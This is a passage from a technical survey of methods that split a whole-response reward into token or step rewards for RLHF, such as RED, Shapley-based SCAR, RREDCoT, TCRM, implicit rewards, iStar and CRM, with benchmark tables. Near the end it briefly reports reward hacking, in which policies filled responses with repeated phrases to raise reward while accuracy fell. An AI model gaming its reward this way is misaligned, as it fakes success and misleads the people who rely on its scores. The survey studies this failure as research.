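| Step | Text | Score of the prefix | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It depends on when you bought it. | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | Within 30 days you get a full refund. | 0.5 | +0.3 |
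| 3 | After that there are two exceptions: | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4 | faulty goods, and items we sent by mistake. | 0.9 | +0.8 |

The rewards add up to 0.9, the score of the full reply. A real reward model rarely gives the prompt alone a score of exactly 0, so the rewards usually add up to the full score minus the prompt-only score. The prompt-only score is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change how the responses rank.

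RED needs no extra calls to the reward model. The model processes text from left to right and forms an internal representation at every token. Its output layer normally turns only the last representation into a score, but RED applies that layer to all of them in the same pass. An earlier manuscript of the work, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, gives the example of a one-sentence answer to whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The 13-token answer scores 0.80. The opening "Yes" gets 0.40, and several tokens get slightly negative rewards.

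RED is potential-based shaping with the prefix score as the potential, so it leaves every true advantage unchanged. Any gain must come from better estimates of those advantages. If an algorithm gives every token the total reward, as GRPO does with one score per response, RED changes nothing. It has an effect only when the algorithm credits each token with the rewards from that token onwards, as PPO does.

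Li and colleagues compared PPO with and without RED on answering questions and summarizing Reddit posts. The table gives the average score from the reward model, then the percentages of the trained model's answers that GPT-4 judged better (wins) and worse (losses) than those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| Task | Base model | Score, PPO | Score, RED | Wins–losses, PPO | Wins–losses, RED |
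|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | 3.475 | 33.5–31.5 | 59.5–20.5 |
| Questions | LLaMA3-8B | 3.965 | 5.625 | 38.0–25.5 | 44.5–31.5 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.155 | 4.504 | 28.5–22.0 | 33.5–28.5 |
| Summaries | LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.222 | 56.5–41.5 | 65.5–32.5 |
| Summaries | LLaMA3-8B | 1.883 | 1.986 | 79.0–19.5 | 78.5–21.5 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.623 | 1.668 | 61.5–30.5 | 67.0–23.0 |

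The reward model's score, which RED optimizes, rose in all six cases. As judged by GPT-4, the margin of wins over losses grew by 37, 18 and 13 points in three cases but changed by less than 3 points in the other three, falling in two of them. So RED helps PPO raise the reward, but the gain in quality seems to depend on the model and the task.

The gains were smaller with RLOO, an algorithm whose baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. On the summaries, the score rose from 0.202 to 0.205. In another test, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harm, adding RED to RLOO raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but lowered the share of safe responses from 44% to 37%.

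### Division by attention

Instead of scoring prefixes, one can look inside the reward model while it scores the finished response. Transformers use *attention weights*, which determine how much each token's representation draws on every other token. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the weights that the final position puts on each token of the response, in the last layer, and average them over that layer's parallel attention units. After rescaling, the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1, and each token gets its share of the score:

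$$r_t = \alpha_t \, R(x,y)$$

A setting called $\beta$ can reserve part of the score for the end of the response, where the whole score normally goes. The method makes no additional calls to the reward model, because the model already computes the weights when it scores the response.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If a good response contains one rude sentence and the reward model attends to it strongly, that sentence gets a large positive reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a response with strong good and bad parts would tend to score near zero, which keeps the misassigned rewards small. But responses often score well in spite of a bad sentence, and that sentence can then still get a large positive reward.

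Their tests covered positive film reviews written by GPT-2, Reddit summaries by the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and single-turn dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. In the dialogue task, an automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model to one trained with the whole reward at the end in 69% of comparisons. Li and colleagues found the reverse on question answering, where LLaMA-7B scored −0.428 with attention-based division and 1.455 with plain PPO. They suggest that attention doesn't capture which parts of a response actually determine the reward model's score.

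### Shapley division

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, compute Shapley shares for a response cut into $N$ units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. The share of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other units, and $v(S)$ is the reward model's score when only the units in $S$ remain and blanks fill the gaps. The shares add up to the full score, and they can be negative. In the paper's example of a film review, the words "disturbing to sit through" get negative rewards and "moving" gets the largest positive one, while attention-based division puts much of the credit on the final full stop.

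For 20 units, an exact calculation would require scoring about a million versions of the response. SCAR approximates it with the Owen value, which arranges the units in a hierarchy of groups and switches each group on or off as a whole. For $N$ units, the number of calls to the reward model then grows with $N^2$. Training on summaries for 1,000 steps still took 48 GPU-hours with tokens as units, compared with 7 with phrases, and the two reached similar rewards.

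Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, avoid the repeated calls. They define a token's influence as the change in reward when a meaningless token replaces it, and they estimate this from the gradient of the reward:

$$\text{influence}_t \approx (e_t - e_{\text{null}}) \cdot \nabla_{e_t} R$$

Here $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and $e_{\text{null}}$ is the list for the meaningless token. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all tokens, whereas the direct calculation needs one pass per token. The approximation assumes that the reward changes linearly between the two tokens, which may be inaccurate when a single word such as "not" reverses the meaning. These influences also needn't add up to the score.

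Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on the same three kinds of task that the attention paper used. Both papers included a baseline that splits the reward evenly over the tokens and so adds no information about which tokens were good. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Method | Reward at the end | Even split | The method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
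| Summaries | Attention | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | Attention | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Film reviews | Shapley | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | Shapley | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | Shapley | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

In the attention paper's dialogue task, the even split alone achieved 0.66 of the 0.77 points gained. In SCAR's dialogue task, with the same kinds of policy and reward model, the even split did worse than giving the whole reward at the end. Such results probably depend a good deal on training settings. Chan and colleagues found that training with the usual reward at the end became unstable as they forced film reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, while even the uninformative split stayed stable. Some of the benefit of these methods evidently comes from having rewards along the way, whether or not they go to the right tokens.

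SCAR's advantage over the even split is larger, especially on summaries. An AI judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from standard training in 61% of comparisons and to those from attention-based training in 60%. For dialogue, the figures were 56% and 55%.

### When a later step changes an earlier reward

The papers on attention and Shapley division both argue that their methods cannot change the best policy. Chan and colleagues treat the attention rewards as potential-based shaping, where the potential is the final score multiplied by the sum of the attention weights so far. Cao and colleagues base their proof on the step rewards adding up to the original score. Equal totals do guarantee the same best policy for an algorithm that maximizes the total exactly, but PPO credits each action only with the rewards from that action onwards. Leaving out the earlier rewards is harmless when the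 action can't affect them, but under these two methods an action can change the rewards given to earlier steps.

Suppose a first sentence scores 0.5 on its own and there are two ways to finish the response. Ending A makes sense only after the first sentence and scores −0.3 alone. Ending B is self-contained and scores 0.9 alone.

| Ending | Full score | Shapley share, sentence 1 | Shapley share, ending | RED reward, ending |
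|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Ending A gives the better response, but most of its credit is assigned to the first sentence. When choosing an ending, an algorithm that counts only future rewards counts 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, so it learns to write B. RED ranks the endings correctly here because the first sentence's reward doesn't depend on the ending. The theorem about potential-based shaping fits RED better for the same reason. It requires a potential that depends only on the text so far, while the attention weights and Shapley shares also depend on later text.

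Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered dividing the score with methods that use later information, but they preferred differences between predictions, partly because they expected the other methods to give noisier rewards. It is unclear how often the reversal in the table occurs in practice, but the gains reported for SCAR suggest that it doesn't ruin training.

### RREDCoT

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and usually a program checks only the answer, so it can't score a partial chain. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own probabilities instead of an outside reward model. It needs a reference answer $y^*$ and a written reference solution $u^*$ for each problem.

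It first cuts the chain at line breaks and similar markers, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was about its next token, so the cuts that remain fall near points where the text could have gone differently. For the chain up to the end of segment $t$, written $u_{\le t}$, the method computes

$$\hat R_t = p(y^* \mid x, u_{\le t}), \qquad \hat v_t = p(u^* \mid x, u_{\le t})$$

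The first number is the probability that the model would give the right answer if it stopped thinking there. The second is the probability that it would go on to write the reference solution. A segment's share of the credit is proportional to the changes in the two:

$$\sigma_t \propto (\hat R_t - \hat R_{t-1}) + (\hat v_t - \hat v_{t-1})$$

If a segment raises the first probability from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second from 0.01 to 0.03, its share before rescaling is 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.32. Computing the shares takes two evaluations at every cut, or about 80 for a chain of 40 segments. The model processes existing text without generating more, but training with RREDCoT still took 1.5 to 2 times the compute of plain GRPO.

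The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts per question:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| Minerva | 90.6 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
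| MATH-500 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five, by 1.9 to 5.8 points. Each year's AIME benchmark has only 30 questions, so 5.8 points is less than two questions. The two runs also used different learning rates, each chosen to suit its method. The result is encouraging but small. A comparison with GRPO using the same amount of compute would be more useful.

Unlike RED, RREDCoT multiplies the GRPO advantage of the whole response by $\sigma_t$, so a segment's credit doesn't include anything that happens later. This resembles the one-step estimate in the ten-step example, which isolates a mistake if the values are right but is misleading otherwise. According to the paper, the shares must add up to 1 to preserve the total reward. In the main run, though, RREDCoT divides them by the sum of their absolute values, so they add up to less than 1 when their signs are mixed.

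### What a score on a fragment means

RED and SCAR both assume that a reward model trained on complete responses gives meaningful scores to incomplete ones. The usual training doesn't ensure this, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the model's output partway through a response. RED applies the output layer to the representations of ordinary tokens in mid-sentence, although that layer was trained on the representation of the last token.

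Even sensible prefix scores may measure how good the text would be if it ended there, rather than the value, which is how good the finished response is likely to be. Step 3 of the refund reply ended with "there are two exceptions:" and got a reward of −0.4. A reply that stopped at that colon would be broken, so a prefix score of 0.1 is reasonable if the text is judged as a complete reply. But the step did no harm, because a competent model would nearly always go on to list the exceptions. The last two columns show what the step rewards might look like if we knew the expected final score at each point, with 0.70 at the start.

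| Step | Score as it stands | RED reward | Expected final score | Value change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.8 | 0.90 | +0.05 |

RED's rewards mostly track how finished the reply looks. They would also do this whenever a response states an objection before answering it or sets up a calculation before doing it.

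The harm from this depends on the algorithm. If each step gets the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, step 3 gets −0.4 + 0.8 = +0.4, and the penalty for the colon disappears. In effect, the prefix score before the step serves as a baseline, which can add noise but no bias. PPO's value function could also cancel the penalty by learning that a large reward usually follows a colon. It would then be correcting the reward model's prefix scores, which were meant to make the value function easier to learn. An algorithm that used −0.4 directly as the step's credit would train the model not to introduce lists.

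Li and colleagues reply that a reward model's output at each token is naturally a running evaluation, and that a redistribution doesn't have to be optimal to be useful. To support the second point, they added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. With noise as large as the spread of the rewards within a response, RED still beat PPO with a single reward at the end. This shows that training tolerates random errors, but errors from scoring incomplete text recur at every colon and every set-up, so more data doesn't average them out. Li and colleagues also accept that their token rewards can't accurately credit each step of reasoning, and they leave mathematics and coding for later work.

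Cao and colleagues write that $v(S)$ would ideally be the expected reward when the current model fills in the missing units, and that blanks are a practical substitute. A response full of gaps is even further from the reward model's training data than a prefix is. They add that the method may not suit rule-based checkers that evaluate only a final answer. Film reviews are probably the easiest case, because half a review still has a recognizable sentiment, while an incomplete proof may have no meaningful score.

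Attention-based division avoids the problem because it scores only the finished response. RREDCoT reduces it, because language models learn to predict what follows any prefix, and the term for the reference solution is meant to cover the case where the model keeps thinking. But under RREDCoT, a correct step towards a different solution can lose credit because it makes the reference solution less likely. Ielanskyi and colleagues admit that the estimates could be nonsensical when a problem has several quite different solutions, but they expect this to be rare in mathematics, where they consider solutions largely unique. Mathematics problems usually have a unique answer, but there can be different ways to reach it or prove it. A geometry problem, for example, may well have both a coordinate proof and a synthetic one.

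Prefix scores can be checked by having the model finish each prefix many times and comparing the average final score with the prefix score. Ielanskyi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for RREDCoT, with 20 continuations at each cut. RREDCoT's credits correlated fairly well with the sampled values, especially late in the chain, and took about 0.3 GPU-hours to compute, while the sampling took roughly 80. RUDDER's predictor has less of RED's problem because it learned to forecast the final score from every point in a game. Training a language reward model to score parts of a response, as *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* does with short segments, would address the cause directly, but it would mean no longer using the existing reward model as it is.

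## How can a reward model be trained on whole-response ratings to score steps?

The usual training leaves a reward model's scores for unfinished text unconstrained. Instead of making do with those scores, developers can build step scores into the prediction that training compares with the ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The reward model scored every moment of both clips, and training applied the Bradley–Terry loss to the sums:

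$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\Big)$$

Nobody rated a single moment, yet the trained model could reward an agent at every moment.

The loss pushes equally on the reward of every moment in a clip. If the model gave the preferred clip a 30% chance of winning, the loss pushes the reward of each of its moments up with a strength of 0.7, and the reward of each moment in the other clip down with the same strength. This is uniform credit again, applied to the reward model instead of the policy. Moments end up with different rewards only because the same parameters score all of them. The pushes cancel for features that appear equally often in winning and losing clips, while the reward for features more common in winning clips keeps rising. Short clips help because each judgement covers fewer moments.

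*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct transfer of this idea to text, in which a response's score is the sum of a reward for every token. Text makes the problem harder because the ratings cover whole responses instead of clips, and because a token's reward can depend on everything written before it. A network can therefore fit the ratings perfectly by giving the whole score to the last token and zero to the rest. Getting useful step scores requires some further change, such as scoring units larger than tokens, combining the rewards differently, adding terms to the loss or giving the reward a special form.

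### Segments

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* scores short segments of text instead of single tokens, because a token is often only part of a word and means little alone. The language model used to initialize the reward model also determines where segments begin. The next token is usually easy to predict within a phrase but harder at the start of a new one, so a new segment begins wherever the entropy of the model's prediction exceeds a cutoff (1.75 in the main experiments). Segments can be up to about twenty tokens long. A response's score is the mean of its segment scores, and training fits these means to ordinary preferences between whole responses.

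The paper uses the mean because the preferred responses in its data seemed better on average throughout, and it says that other data may need another rule. PPO then maximizes the sum of the segment rewards, which can rise while the mean falls. For example, adding a segment worth 0.5 to a response with one segment worth 1 lowers the mean to 0.75 but raises the sum to 1.5. The method also rescales each reward by the typical mean and spread at that relative position in a response, so a typical segment gets a reward of about zero. This probably reduces the conflict between the sum and the mean.

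The table gives results for Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Both benchmarks consist of general requests and measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model scores | PPO rewards | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before PPO) | – | 18.89 | 25.1 |
| Responses | Responses | 27.05 | 31.3 |
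| Sentences | Sentences | 25.56 | 32.8 |
| Tokens | Tokens | 27.82 | 27.2 |
| Segments | Segments | 31.05 | 34.0 |
| Responses | Segments | 14.39 | 11.1 |
| Segments | Responses | 27.15 | 30.9 |

Using an ordinary reward model to score segments made the language model worse than it was before training. Using the segment model to give one score per response worked about as well as using an ordinary reward model, so the gain seems to come from rewarding segments during PPO rather than from better judgement of whole responses. Scaling the rewards mattered even more, as the segment method itself scored only 17 to 20 on AlpacaEval with simpler scaling or none. Unsuitable scaling may therefore also explain part of the ordinary reward model's failure. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, segment rewards raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.20 to 25.11.

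### Sentences

Qiu and colleagues use whole sentences, because people tend to judge an essay piece by piece. A small pretrained network called SaT finds the boundaries, which copes better than punctuation rules with decimals and code. The reward for sentence $c_i$ is the change in the model's score across it, the same difference that RED uses:

$$\hat r(c_i) = R_i - R_{i-1}, \qquad R_i = r(x, c_1, \ldots, c_i)$$

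The response's score is a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i \hat r(c_i)$, and training fits it to whole-response preferences. If all the weights are equal, the middle terms cancel and the prompt's score drops out of the comparison, leaving an ordinary reward model. In the experiments, the model with equal weights picked the preferred response on RewardBench 78.00% of the time, exactly as often as the ordinary one.

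So the method learns its weights. An attention mechanism compares each prefix with the full response and gives more weight to sentences whose prefix is closer to it. Rearranging the sum for a response of $n$ sentences shows what this does to the scores in the middle:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i (R_i - R_{i-1}) = w_n R_n + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (w_i - w_{i+1}) R_i - w_1 R_0$$

The difference between neighbouring sentences' weights determines how a prefix score $R_i$ affects the loss. When a response wins, training raises $R_i$ if the weight falls after sentence $i$ and lowers it if the weight rises. The loss doesn't require $R_i$ to predict how the response will turn out, so any useful meaning in the sentence scores has to arise indirectly.

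Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.72% with learned weights and 76.37% with summed token rewards. Most of the gain over the ordinary model came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 81.83% to 88.89%; gains on safety and difficult chat were under one point. In reinforcement learning with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an AI judge preferred the model trained with sentence rewards to the ordinarily trained one in 58.5% of comparisons. Correcting for length reduced this to 51.4%, so much of the apparent improvement may come from longer answers.

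The sentence model also won 76.5% of comparisons, or 59.5% after correction for length, against a version that took differences between an ordinary reward model's scores at sentence ends. RED, however, gained from nearly the same subtraction. One possible reason for the difference is that most of RED's gains came with PPO, whose value function can absorb some of the errors in prefix scores, while Qiu and colleagues used REINFORCE++, which has no value function.

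### Temporally coherent reward modelling

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, starts from a definition of what a score in mid-response should mean: the expected final score, given the text so far. For the refund reply that broke off at "there are two exceptions:", this would be about 0.85 instead of 0.1, provided that replies in the training data usually go on to list the exceptions. The method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on the last token and adds two penalties, or regularisers. With $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $K$ for the last token, they are

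$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (r_k - \bar r_K)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_{k-1} - \bar r_k)^2$$

The bar marks a number that training treats as fixed, so that only the earlier score moves.

Suppose the same opening appears in four responses, three with a final score of 0.9 and one with 0.1. The lookahead penalty is smallest when the opening's score is 0.7, the mean of the four final scores and so the expected final score. The smoothness penalty trains each score to predict the next one, and working back from the end gives the same answer. Without the bar, it would also pull later scores towards earlier ones, and the best score at each position would lie halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. Both penalties correspond to standard ways of training PPO's value function. *FreePRM* (2025) describes OVM, an older method for mathematics. OVM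 resembles the lookahead penalty but fits each partial solution's score to whether the final answer was correct.

Nikulkov trained on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and held out a tenth for testing. One test gave the model only the first half of each response and measured how often it ranked the preferred response higher; chance is 50%. The last two columns show results for the implicit rewards described below.

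| Base model | Ordinary, half | Ordinary, full | TCRM, half | TCRM, full | Implicit, half | Implicit, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0 | 83.9 | 63.5 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 90.3 | 74.3 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.1 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 93.6 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 92.6 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 79.8 | 84.4 |

TCRM greatly improved accuracy on half-responses without reducing it on full ones. The largest model scored highest on half-responses, at 88.9%, though its ordinary version already reached 60.1%. The improvement also depends on the data. With Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless preferences, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose only from 53.3% to 66.1% on half-responses, though accuracy on full responses was only 72.5%. Too strong a penalty lowers accuracy on full responses, which fell from 92.6% to 72.8% in one test of the lookahead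 penalty alone.

The scores only approximate the expected final score. When a mid-response score is high, the final score tends to be even higher, so the model adjusts its scores too little for the evidence so far. The scores are also based on continuations like those in the training data, whereas the value used for credit assignment is the expected final score when the current policy writes the rest of the response.

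As a value function, TCRM mainly saved memory and time. Using one frozen TCRM as both reward model and value function cut PPO's peak memory by 27% and its time per step by 19%. A variant that trained a small adapter for the value function produced a language model no better than the one from ordinary PPO. An AI judge preferred the variant's model in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary PPO model in 34.3%.

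### Implicit rewards

In reinforcement learning from preferences, developers usually penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a strength $\beta$. A standard result gives the best policy under that penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

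$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a Bradley–Terry comparison. In 2023 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used this cancellation in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which treats the scaled log-ratio as the reward and so trains a language model $\pi_\theta$ on preferences without a separate reward model.

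A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term is an *implicit reward* for one token, and adding the terms within a step gives the step's reward. Here is an invented response with three steps and $\beta = 1$:

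| Step | Reference probability | Trained probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.693 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.386 |
| Whole response | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.693 |

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, worked out what these numbers estimate. Rafailov and others had already argued that DPO-trained models contain a kind of value function; Yuan and colleagues showed that this follows from the log-ratio form, whatever the loss. Take the running total after token $t$, divide it by $\beta$ and exponentiate it. The result is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the prefix. It also equals the average ratio for the full response when the reference model writes the ending:

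$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \,\Big|\, y_{\le t}\right] = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} \sum_{\text{endings}} \pi_\theta(\text{ending} \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

When we average $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the reference model's endings, the reference model's probabilities for those endings cancel, and the trained model's add up to one. The running total is therefore $\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$, and a step's reward is how much the step changes this total.

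This quantity is an exponential average of the outcome reward, though Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. An exponential average gives more weight to endings with higher rewards. For two equally likely endings with rewards 0 and 1, the ordinary average is 0.5, while the exponential average is 0.62 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 with $\beta = 0.05$, the setting in their experiments. At that setting, a step that cuts the chance of success from 100% to 50% would lower the average by only 0.03. Yuan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the quantity lies between the mean and the maximum, because a weak model may rarely find the correct endings that exist.

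The identity also holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it isn't evidence that the step rewards are accurate. They are accurate only if the whole-response reward is right for the many possible endings that training never covered. But the form does prevent the reward model from arbitrarily putting all the credit on the last token, because the totals for full responses determine the reward of every prefix.

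Yuan and colleagues trained reward models with several losses on solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, eight for each of 33,000 maths problems. Each solution was labelled only by whether its final answer was right. One of the losses was plain cross-entropy on this label, which doesn't need pairs of responses. They tested the reward models by *best-of-N* selection on the MATH-500 benchmark. A language model writes N solutions, the reward model scores each by its lowest-scoring step, and only the top solution counts. The table averages accuracy over three solution-writing models and N of 4, 16 and 64.

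| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit, DPO loss | 50.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Math-Shepherd (reimplemented) | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV (reimplemented) | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own probabilities, no reward training | 45.8 |

Math-Shepherd labels each step by sampling continuations from it, so it needed about 39 times as much compute as the cross-entropy version. The implicit models did slightly better with far less compute, but all these differences in performance are small, and the untrained model's probabilities came within five points of the best. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the implicit model brought no consistent gain, though Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy. DPO training produced the best judge but lowered the model's own accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 25.8%.

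### PRIME and iStar

A fixed reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, which keeps training the implicit reward model alongside the policy, using new responses and their pass-or-fail results. The reward model gives every token its own reward. It is trained with a cross-entropy loss, which limits PRIME to tasks with a binary outcome.

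Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt the idea to agents in a method called iStar. A step is now everything the agent writes in one turn, meaning its reasoning and its action. At each round of training the agent makes several attempts at a task, and a checker or a reward model sorts them into better and worse ones. The DPO loss then trains a model $\pi_\phi$ on pairs of whole attempts, leaving out the text that came from the environment. The step reward compares that model with $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, the agent as it was when it made the attempts:

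$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's text in turn $t$ and $o_{1:t}$ is what it has observed. An action gets a positive reward if training on the better attempts made it more likely. iStar normalizes these rewards over all steps in the group of attempts and adds the result to a GRPO-style advantage for the whole attempt. An action's total credit therefore still depends partly on whether the attempt succeeded.

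Liu and colleagues tested this in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy an item that fits a description, and in VisualSokoban, a puzzle where it must push boxes onto targets. The figures are success rates averaged over three runs.

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, whole-attempt reward only | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | – |
| GiGPO, which compares actions from identical states | 84.1 | 85.9 |
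| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

In a separate single-run comparison on WebShop, rewarding each token instead of each turn reduced iStar's success rate from 89.1% to 82.0%. This supports the view that token rewards are too noisy for long tasks, but one run is weak evidence because results for the same method vary by several points.

The method also works where no program can check success. In SOTOPIA, agents with private social goals hold conversations, and GPT-4o rates how well they met those goals from 0 to 10. On the hard scenarios, adding iStar to GRPO training raised a Llama model's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

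### Conditional Reward Modeling

For Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, the weakness of implicit rewards is that training only makes the step rewards add up to the right total, without saying how any one step bears on the outcome. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), gives each step a probability with a direct meaning. Let $h(t)$ be the chance that step $t$ is the one that makes a correct answer unreachable, given that the solution was still sound before it. The chance that a solution of $T$ steps ends correctly is then a product, and its logarithm splits into step rewards:

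$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - h(t)\big), \qquad r_t = \log\big(1 - h(t)\big), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log S(T)$$

If three steps have $h$ values of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.6, the chance of a correct answer is 0.36. The rewards are −0.05, −0.05 and −0.92, so the third step gets most of the penalty. Assigning rewards this way is potential-based shaping, with the logarithm of the success probability as the potential.

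One loss raises $S(T)$ for correct solutions, and another lowers it for wrong ones. Both need only the final result, but they can't locate an error, because swapping the values of $h$ between steps leaves $S(T)$ unchanged. CRM therefore adds a third loss that raises the probability of the error occurring at its labelled position. The labels come from the Math-Shepherd dataset, so CRM does not learn from whole-response ratings alone.

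CRM needed the extra labels to beat a simple majority vote in best-of-128 selection on MATH-500. It reached 56.6% accuracy with all of the error positions, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none, while a majority vote among the 128 answers got 44.8%. Without error positions, accuracy fell steadily from 47.0% with eight candidates to 38.2% with 128, evidently because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the reward model overrated.

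Zhang and colleagues then used CRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Answer check" means a reward for a correct final answer, which PRIME also used.

| Benchmark | Answer check only | PRIME | CRM only | CRM and answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| Minerva | 38.6 | 29.4 | 40.0 | 43.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 40.8 | 39.3 | 42.1 |
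| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 43.3 | 33.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 |

Only CRM beat the answer check on all six benchmarks, though by just two to four questions on AIME. PRIME beat the answer check on three and did worse on two. Two other process reward models, trained on the same data as CRM, led to reward hacking. The policy filled its responses with repeated phrases, and the reward rose while accuracy fell. CRM's rewards can never be positive, so repetition can't accumulate reward. Non-positive rewards aren't enough to make training work, though. Taking logarithms of the other models' scores also makes them non-positive, and training then failed in the opposite way, with responses shrinking. CRM may avoid both failures because it penalizes sound steps very little.

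### Checks against step labels

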